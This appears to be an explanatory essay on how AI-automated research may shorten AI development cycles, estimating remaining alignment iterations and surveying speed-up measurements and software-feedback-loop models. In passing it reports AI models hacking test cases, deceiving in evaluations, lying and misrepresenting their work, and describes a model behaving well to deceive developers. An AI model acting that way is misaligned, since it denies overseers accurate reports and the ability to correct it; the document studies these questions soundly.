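# How AI-automated research shortens AI development cycles, and how many alignment iterations that leaves

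## What a development cycle gives alignment research, and what automation changes

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and to find out when they don't. Most of this work today is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A few companies build the most capable of these models. A company first trains a base model on a very large body of text, which can take months. It then trains the model further, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. The company tests the result, releases it or uses it internally, and starts on the next model. Alignment researchers work within this cycle, studying what goes wrong in one model and applying the lessons to the next.

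AI systems now do a growing part of the work of building AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that they write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, and considers whether advances that would otherwise take years could arrive in months or less. If so, development cycles would get shorter, or each cycle would produce a bigger jump in capability, or both. Alignment researchers would then have less to learn from before very capable systems arrive. How much less depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse.

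### The case for learning from each model

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the general argument for this way of working. Scientists and engineers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. Methods for detecting and reducing safety problems may be extremely hard to plan in advance, so researchers have to develop them by trying them out. It adds that small models are not enough, because some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, for instance once a model can deceive people successfully, and because some safety methods work only on large models. On this view, each more capable model gives researchers evidence they could not have had earlier.

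In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI in 2023, describes worrying habits in the early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hack test cases instead of solving the problem, OpenAI's o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, and its o3 lied often. While at OpenAI, Leike had told 80,000 Hours that the field had an angle of attack it could "actually iterate on". He was then aiming to align the next model, which he called GPT-N+1, and he thought this was substantially easier than aligning a superintelligence directly.

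The plan works only if the next model is not too different from the present one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps as long as the inputs to AI progress (computing power, data, research effort) grow gradually. If this holds, developers can test their methods as capabilities rise, prepare for what the next few scales might plausibly bring, and defer the rest. They can also tolerate some surprises, provided these are not too large, too frequent or too general.

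Progress can be continuous in this sense and still be fast. Shah and colleagues define continuity relative to inputs rather than calendar time. Automated research is itself an input, so capabilities could jump within a few months and still count as continuous if research effort had jumped too. They write that such a period would leave very little calendar time to notice problems and react. They expect developers to foresee the risks now being deferred only as long as safety research accelerates in parallel.

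John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* draws a much darker lesson from the same loop of trying, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He argues that people will probably fix the problems they can see and iterate on, so the dangerous worlds are mostly the ones in which the loop breaks. A sudden jump in capability would break it, because the first system past the jump has to be right on the first try. So would a model that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. But Wentworth is more interested in less dramatic failures. A software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard will get software that fails silently, and he thinks that training on human approval similarly removes some problems and makes the others harder to see. Other harms take too long to show, as with leaded petrol, where decades of large-scale use revealed harms that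 no laboratory test would have found.

A commenter replied that iterative design works by degrees. The commenter said that training on human approval fixes some problems and hides others, and that the open question is whether it fixes enough to get developers past the threshold they need. Wentworth still put the chance that relying on iterative design fails for artificial general intelligence close to 1. If he is right, the number of iterations left hardly matters. The commenter's view seems the better guide to the models of the last few years, since people did notice the failures on Leike's list, but it is a weaker guide to later models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned but still treats the problem as open. Anthropic had already acknowledged in 2023 that the worst scenarios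 might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist.

Wentworth's objection is relevant to what should count as a round, because developers who train a model until the symptom disappears have not necessarily learned anything.

### What counts as a generation

An *alignment iteration* here means one round in which researchers find a failure in a model, work out its cause, fix it and check that the fix holds. The *alignment cycle time* is the calendar time one iteration takes. A *generation* is a model that is more capable than the last one by a fixed, stated amount, called the *capability step*. The *generation interval* is the calendar time between one generation and the next.

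A step can be measured in *software doublings*, each an improvement in algorithms, data or code that halves the computing power a given capability requires. After three doublings, a developer can reach the same capability with an eighth of the computing power, or use the same computing power for a more capable model. New chips add further capability, which this unit does not count. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to weigh gains in efficiency against the ability to do new things. Toby Ord (2026) argues more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, so the same progress can look steady on one reasonable measure and explosive on another. A step of three doublings is therefore a convention. It fixes the gain in efficiency but not the number of new kinds of failure, so one step might bring none and the next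 might bring several.

Even so, it is a better measure than product names. Suppose a company trains a single base model in one year, puts it through four rounds of reinforcement learning and releases three of the results. An outsider could count one, three or four generations, and none of these counts would measure how far capabilities had moved. A release may just be a cheaper version of an existing model, and a round of reinforcement learning may change little or a lot.

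What counts as a development cycle matters for alignment. Chan and colleagues note that developers can improve the same model repeatedly through post-training, the work that follows the base training run, without waiting for another run of three months or more. Leike's examples of failures come from the period when companies scaled up reinforcement learning. Counting only new base models could miss when these failures first appeared, while counting every release would assume that each one gave researchers new evidence, which it may not have.

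Ord uses a related term, *generation time*, for how long one cycle of a feedback loop takes when AI improves AI. Improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds. Improving pretraining, the base training run, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology would take decades. Ord suggests that regulators might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

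Ord also insists on separating generation time from doubling time. A loop that takes one second and doubles capability has the same doubling time as a loop that takes two seconds and quadruples it. When doubling times fall, either the loops have become shorter or each loop achieves more, and an observer cannot tell which from the doubling time alone. Ord compares the length of a loop and the gain it produces to the run and rise of a slope. Alignment researchers get less time with each model if loops are shorter, and fewer models on the way to a given level of capability if each loop achieves more.

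### The counting rule

Three relations connect these quantities. They follow arithmetically from the definitions above and are not findings from the literature, although the one for the interval is a rearrangement of Ord's formula for doubling time.

- Generations left = capability distance to the endpoint ÷ capability step.
- Generation interval = capability step ÷ pace of progress.
- Completed alignment iterations = at most the elapsed time ÷ alignment cycle time.

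The number of alignment iterations left depends on the chosen endpoint. One could count up to superintelligence. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, prefers a nearer target, which is AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Such systems could then do much of the remaining work. A nearer endpoint leaves fewer generations of AI to learn from, but researchers also have less to achieve before reaching it.

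If an endpoint is nine software doublings away and each generation is a capability step of three doublings, three generations remain. The pace of progress affects only how long they take. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If that rate held, each generation would take 13.5 months and the endpoint would be 40.5 months away. In the next case, progress is three times as fast and, purely for illustration, an alignment iteration takes six months.

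| Case | Time per doubling | Capability step | Generations left | Generation interval | Time to endpoint | Alignment cycle time | Full iterations, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 4.5 months | 3 doublings | 3 | 13.5 months | 40.5 months | 6 months | 6 |
| Triple pace, same step | 1.5 months | 3 doublings | 3 | 4.5 months | 13.5 months | 6 months | 2 |
| Triple pace, same interval | 1.5 months | 9 doublings | 1 | 13.5 months | 13.5 months | 6 months | 2 |
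| Triple pace, same step, alignment work also three times as fast | 1.5 months | 3 doublings | 3 | 4.5 months | 13.5 months | 2 months | 6 |

At the present pace, researchers can study today's model and two intermediate ones before the endpoint, with time for two full iterations on each. If the pace triples and the step between models stays the same, researchers still get all those models, but a six-month iteration no longer fits into the 4.5 months between them. The next generation arrives while researchers are still working on the last, so they end up checking their fix on a different model from the one that showed the failure.

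The outcome is different if developers cannot shorten the interval, for instance because training runs still take as long as before. Chan and colleagues mention that long runs could limit the rate of progress even while the capability gap between generations grows. In the table, a single step then covers all nine doublings between today's model and the system researchers are preparing for. Researchers again complete at most two iterations, but both are on today's model. Ord lists this among the dangers of AI that improves AI, because larger jumps per release take away society's chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful systems.

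The value of two completed iterations therefore depends on when the important failures first appear. If they already occur in milder form in today's models, researchers may learn a good deal from two rounds on today's model. But if they appear only above some level of capability, as Anthropic feared, researchers may never see them in those rounds, and intermediate models are more useful than extra months. In that case, larger steps between models do harm even without faster progress. At the present pace, a single step of nine doublings would still leave 40.5 months, enough for six iterations, but all of them would be on the old model.

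The limit applies to sequential rounds, each building on the one before. Ten teams can raise the total by working on ten failures at once, but they cannot start on a failure that no existing model has yet shown. Researchers may also fall short of the limit, because a round that ends with the wrong diagnosis still takes six months.

### Two open questions

How short the intervals between AI generations become depends on how much automated research speeds up progress, whether better AI keeps speeding up research without more chips (the software feedback loop), and whether developers can shorten stages such as training runs. Some of these factors could shorten the interval while others make each generation a larger step, so a forecast of faster progress is not enough to determine which row of the table applies.

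The number of iterations also depends on whether alignment work speeds up as much as capability work does. If it does, as in the bottom row of the table, the number returns to six. Carlsmith describes the opposite case, in which fast, plentiful AI labour takes over capability research while safety work still waits on slow, scarce humans. He argues that those humans would not have enough time unless capability research were deliberately slowed or safety needed little AI labour. He is more hopeful about automating empirical alignment research, which people can evaluate much as they evaluate normal science, than about automating conceptual work, which is checked mainly by humans thinking about it.

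Shah and colleagues expect AI to accelerate safety and capability research at roughly similar rates in the foreseeable future, because the two share tasks such as implementing experiments, creating datasets and modelling rewards. Beyond that, they find the balance hard to predict. Ord, by contrast, thinks AI that improves AI would likely speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it. Much of the disagreement depends on how researchers spend the six months. If they mostly code and run experiments, the argument from shared tasks is strong. If they spend most of the time working out why a model failed and judging whether the fix worked, the speed-up in coding will be a poor guide to how many rounds they can complete.

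## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research today

Coding is also the part of AI research on which companies publish the most figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only production code. The 80% is, if anything, an underestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line to its author, and some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude came from automatic code generators rather than people.

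But this figure measures who wrote the code, not how long the work took. An engineer may spend an afternoon describing a change, reading Claude's attempt and sending it back, and every line will still count as Claude's. Chan and colleagues quote similar statements from OpenAI, which uses code-executing agents in training, evaluating and securing future models, and from Google, which uses AI in almost all work that involves writing code. AI assistance is clearly widespread, but these statements would be true even if it saved researchers only ten minutes a day.

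Tests on single tasks come closer to measuring speed. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These figures measure how fast the finished code runs, not how much sooner a researcher finishes a project, and Anthropic warns that they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much AI speeds up research.

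Some of Anthropic's other examples do compare working time. An engineer had Claude investigate a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and in about two hours Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days. In April 2026 Claude also shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer overseeing it estimated would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic lists these fixes among the work that would not have happened otherwise, so the estimate doesn't measure time saved. A company choosing examples will also tend to choose successes. Chan and colleagues point out that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

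### Why a fast step does not make a fast project

A research project has many steps, and the steps that AI does not speed up soon take most of the time. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a share *p* of the original working time goes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

Speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI speeds up 80 hours of a 100-hour project tenfold, those hours shrink to 8, but the other 20 remain. The project then takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so the speed-up could not exceed 5 times.

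| Share of original time that AI speeds up | Speed-up on that share | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 52 times | 4.6 times |
| 80% | unlimited | 5 times |
| 40% | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 80%, with 10 extra hours of review per 100 | 10 times | 2.6 times |

The formula uses the share of working time that AI speeds up, so Anthropic's figure of 80% of code cannot be used directly. If coding takes half of a project's hours and AI writes 80% of the code, AI speeds up at most 40% of the hours, as in the fourth row. The remaining work can also grow. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff started producing more code, and the last row shows how much a modest amount of extra review would reduce the speedup.

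The formula can also underestimate the speedup, because it assumes researchers keep following the same steps. Once code takes little time to write, they may run ten quick experiments instead of spending a week deciding which one to run. This helps only if they have enough computing power to run all ten.

Anthropic thinks people still have the advantage in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognizing dead ends. It tested this on 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude, chosen because the researcher had taken a detour. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's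 next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. So the models can often improve on a mistake, but researchers who handed over all such decisions would probably lose many good decisions of their own.

### Output per researcher

A measure of a person's total output should, in principle, account for the slow steps. The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

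In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway. An earlier Anthropic study of its own staff had found that engineers were using AI for tasks they had previously neglected, and counting those tasks at full value would inflate the gain. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than 4. Respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

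By October 2026 the estimates were much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls and interviews in which Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. This was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the poll answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

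Amdahl's law is a rough check on the factor of 12. If a person gets twelve times as much done, at most a twelfth of their old work, about 8%, can still go at the old speed. Anthropic describes setting the direction of research as a single-digit percentage of the work, so a factor of 12 is not impossible. But it would leave almost no time for reviewing code, talking to colleagues or waiting for an experiment to finish. It seems more likely that many respondents were thinking of the tasks on which AI helps them most.

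Better surveys would help somewhat. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, recommends larger samples, different framing and more granular answer options. But even with better questions, each respondent sees only their own job, and employees who all code faster may still have to wait for the same chips.

### The share of research that AI leads

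In September 2026 Anthropic used work records instead of personal estimates. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces three sets of figures, on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic produced the research figure by reviewing Slack messages and other internal documents and placing the work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3 AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

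Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and it led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may misjudge how much of a task another model did.

The rise from February to August is striking, but it is hard to convert into a speedup. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at the old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 1.4 times faster. If the work on which Claude collaborates, roughly another 64%, also went twice as fast, the overall speedup would be about 2.4 times. The index is consistent with both cases. It may also include many small tasks that researchers would never have taken on without Claude, in which case Claude now leads less than 26%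 of their original work.

The index also covers all AI research at the company, and safety work is a small part of that. In the week of July 13 to 20, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for the AI-driven part. The index could therefore rise a lot with little change in how alignment researchers work.

### The pace of progress itself

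Alignment researchers most need to know whether AI is making more capable models arrive sooner. METR studied this inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, using staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5.

METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

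METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considers this number very uncertain. Progress can also accelerate because a company spends more on training, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this acceleration. Although AI still helped mostly by assisting human researchers, there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

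Anthropic's published estimates had been somewhat lower. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites two of the system cards that Anthropic publishes alongside new models. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR arrived at 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express lists three such models, whose training runs ended between July and October. As thezvi notes, someone looking only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and that the rate did not change lastingly. The case for a sustained doubling depends a good deal on a few models that outsiders cannot test.

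Outsiders cannot check most of the other evidence either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

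METR reached its own conclusions about Anthropic's pace, which is useful because a company about to sell shares to the public might have reason to exaggerate. It found that Anthropic's public risk report of August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR accepts no payment from AI companies for this work, though they give it access to their models. METR's report is the best available evidence on the progress speed-up, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

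Whether the pace has doubled also matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles growing risks and includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks it already has. She may be right, but METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, and it acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic sustained a faster pace before then, doubling the more recent pace would not meet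 the threshold.

### Why research speeds up more than progress

Employees report a factor of 12, and METR finds a factor of about 2. Both can be roughly right, because researchers' labor is only one of the things that improve models. Cotra works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much faster the research itself is going.

Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast as before for capability to grow twice as fast. If software used to supply half of the growth, it has to improve three times as fast, and if it used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates that the required software speed-up is 2.5 to 3 times, then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the overall speed-up and AI's part in it.

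Better software in turn takes both labor and experiments, and experiments need chips. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute are about equally important and combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labor. If experimental compute stays on its previous trend, doubling that pace takes 4 times the labor and tripling it takes 9 times. Doubling the pace of overall progress would therefore require a research speed-up of 4 to 9 times.

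She then raises the estimate, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and each further improvement takes more work. She thinks that after several months at the new pace, the research speed-up may be about 10, though it could plausibly be much higher or lower. A speed-up of 10 means that every researcher gets ten days of work done in each calendar day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because a team of ten does less than ten times as much valuable work per hour as one person.

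Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 that employees reported. The match only mildly supports either number, because her result depends heavily on the assumption that labor and experimental compute are equally important. If labor counted for two thirds and experimental compute for one third, software progress two to three times as fast would need only about 3 to 5 times the labor. Anthropic may also have increased its experimental compute faster than before, and METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. Either way, the research speed-up is clearly larger than the speed-up in software progress, so a factor of 10 in research does not mean that the next generation arrives in a tenth of the time.

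AI's acceleration of research will not necessarily sustain itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that each point of capability has added about 9% to research productivity, but their model requires 15% for the acceleration to be self-sustaining.

### A range for today's progress speed-up

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 compares two periods and includes causes other than AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration across that range, the progress speed-up due to AI is between about 1.2 and 2.6. The same calculation reduces the benchmark index's 1.9 to about 1.7. These seem the most defensible figures for Anthropic in October 2026, though the 80% is a rough judgment and the range doesn't account for error in it.

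The true value could be lower still if benchmarks are misleading. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to train for, and progress on harder-to-check work may have accelerated less. The estimate would also be too high if progress was unusually slow during the comparison period, or if a single jump in 2026 was mistaken for a new trend.

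Other errors would make 2.6 too low. Anthropic's engineers already had Claude Code for the last eight months of the comparison period, so the comparison leaves out whatever AI was contributing by then. Progress without AI might also have slowed over the past year as good ideas became harder to find. If so, AI has contributed more than the comparison suggests, because it also offset that slowdown.

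The range may not hold for other companies, because METR assessed only Anthropic. OpenAI and Google describe widespread use of AI in their research, but Chan and colleagues find that companies report such indicators incompletely and unevenly. Outside forecasts have not been a reliable substitute. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range.

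## From research speed-up to pace of progress: models of the software feedback loop

AI multiplied Anthropic's pace of progress by between 1.2 and 2.6, according to METR's figures, in a year when people still directed most of the research. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on the software feedback loop. Each round of AI improving AI could be quicker than the last, or slower if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them. Most attempts to work out which will happen use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research across a whole economy.

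### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the loop with two quantities. Software quality, *A*, is how much developers get out of a given amount of computing power, so a software doubling doubles *A*. Research effort, *E*, is how much research work is going on at a given moment. Software quality then grows at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research work adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1 they gain less, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives growth as a proportion of existing quality:

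growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

Extra effort raises the growth rate, but past progress lowers it because researchers find the easiest improvements first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, maintaining the same rate of progress has taken many more researchers over time.

Companies can add human researchers only as fast as they can hire them, but once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort. If an improvement halves the computing power that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a human researcher a working day. Chan and colleagues therefore estimate that one company's chips could initially run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing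 power to run than today's models.

They write this as *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Substituting it into the growth rate gives

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where *c* is another constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress fades. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the ratio λ ÷ β, so the dividing line is at *r* = 1.

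More intuitively, *r* is the number of times software doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. If *r* is 2, one doubling of effort leads to two doublings of software, which let the same chips supply two more doublings of effort, and those lead to four doublings of software. If *r* is one half, each round gives half as many doublings as the round before. Researchers can estimate *r* from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew.

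### Estimates of r and a tenfold pace in 17 months

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, where the 90% interval (1.07 to 3.21) starts just above the dividing line of 1. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, start well below it. Taken at face value, these estimates make acceleration more likely than not, but the loop could plausibly fade.

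Chan and colleagues used the averages across the three fields, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate how fast progress could become. The difference between them is 0.39, so each software doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at the recent 4.5 months. The second then takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. Progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 8.5 doublings. For nine doublings, the total is

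4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The same nine doublings would take 40.5 months if each took 4.5 months.

The 17 months begin when AI has taken over all AI research, which has not happened yet. Chan and colleagues assume that progress at that point is no faster than it has been recently. Millions of extra researchers would surely speed it up at once, so in that respect 17 months may be too long.

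This estimate looks too short because it uses a λ of 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They say that λ and β are hard to estimate separately from the data, but hope that the ratio is still usable. However, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If λ were 0.6 and *r* stayed the same, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and reaching a tenfold pace would take about 37 months. The prediction that progress will accelerate is therefore better supported than any particular date.

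The formula also fails if extrapolated far enough. If each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, any number of doublings takes less than 19 months in total, so the model implies infinite progress within that time. In reality, *r* must eventually fall below 1 because computation has physical limits. Chan and colleagues accept this and say that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

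### Adding an initial jump and a ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models both a sudden gain at full automation and a limit to how good software can get. They imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Its research labor rises 900-fold while its stock of chips stays the same. The outcome then depends largely on three uncertain numbers.

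| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort (*r*) at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on a survey of five AI researchers who considered this scenario. On average, the researchers expected overall AI progress to become 5 times faster. If software supplies half of AI progress and chips the rest, software progress would have to become 10 times faster. When the researchers judged each source of speed separately, such as having fewer bugs or running smaller experiments, their answers implied 28 times. A simple formula that weights labor and experiments equally gives about 15. In that formula, thinking 30 times as fast makes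 progress 5.5 times faster, while having 30 times as many researchers makes it only 2.8 times faster, because parallel work overlaps. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

They acknowledge that their estimate of the distance to the limits is closer to guesswork. They start from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning, and suppose that training an AI researcher takes about 10^28. Software could then become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. They think better data and learning algorithms could improve on human learning by a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion. In their model, *r* declines steadily as software approaches the limit, and reaches zero there.

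Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, more than three years of AI progress happened in less than one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years of progress did. Three years of progress means three years at the recent combined rate from chips and software. Because the model holds chips constant, software has to advance by six years' worth to match that. In a variant where AI's help builds up over five years, the chance of fitting three years of progress into one stays about the same, and the chance of fitting in ten rises to about 30%. They say they have little confidence in the specific numbers, but they do think it meaningful that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster and might be ten times faster, while thirty times faster would require a new paradigm.

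Their results come about differently from the 17-month calculation. In their model, each doubling time is the previous one multiplied by 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)), where *p* is the effect of extra labor on the pace after allowing for overlap and the need for chips. With their median values, *p* = 0.3 and *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so ten doublings would raise the pace by only about 40%, even if *r* did not decline. Most of the early speed therefore comes from the eightfold jump, and progress could be very fast for a while even if the loop is fading. With *r* at 0.8, and ignoring the ceiling, a company would still get through about 19 doublings in the first year, compared with 4 at the recent pace.

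Those doublings are smaller than the ones in the 17-month calculation. Davidson and Houlden count a doubling whenever an improvement is as useful as having twice as many copies of the AI, which they think has recently happened every three months. They estimate that the computing power needed for training halves about every six months, so two of their doublings equal one software doubling.

Their 60% also assumes that full automation has already happened. Forecasts without that assumption are lower. In an August 2025 METR study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power (chips and software combined) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

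### The loop before full automation

Cunningham and colleagues analyze the period when people still do part of the work. Their main tool is the elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one of its inputs rises by 1%. They follow the loop around from software efficiency to AI capability, from capability to research effort, and from effort back to software efficiency, and multiply the elasticities along the way. Progress accelerates without any extra people or chips if

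return to research effort × response of effort to capability × response of capability to software efficiency > 1

The first factor plays the same role as *r*. At full automation, research effort grows in proportion to software quality, so the other two factors multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to *r* > 1. Before full automation, a 1% improvement in software adds less than 1% to research effort, so *r* must exceed 1 by enough to compensate.

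They estimate the return to research effort at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. From these two estimates, they derive a threshold of a 15% gain in research productivity per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

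To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. Opus 4.8 is 16 points ahead. If staff productivity quadrupled over that period, as Anthropic's survey suggested, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The fourfold figure is probably too high, so the true gain per point may have been even smaller.

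The gap between 9% and 15% depends on uncertain inputs. The threshold assumes that software efficiency triples each year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold growth. That would more than double the return to research effort and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculate. The other input, growth in research effort, may also be wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, the return on it is lower and the threshold is higher.

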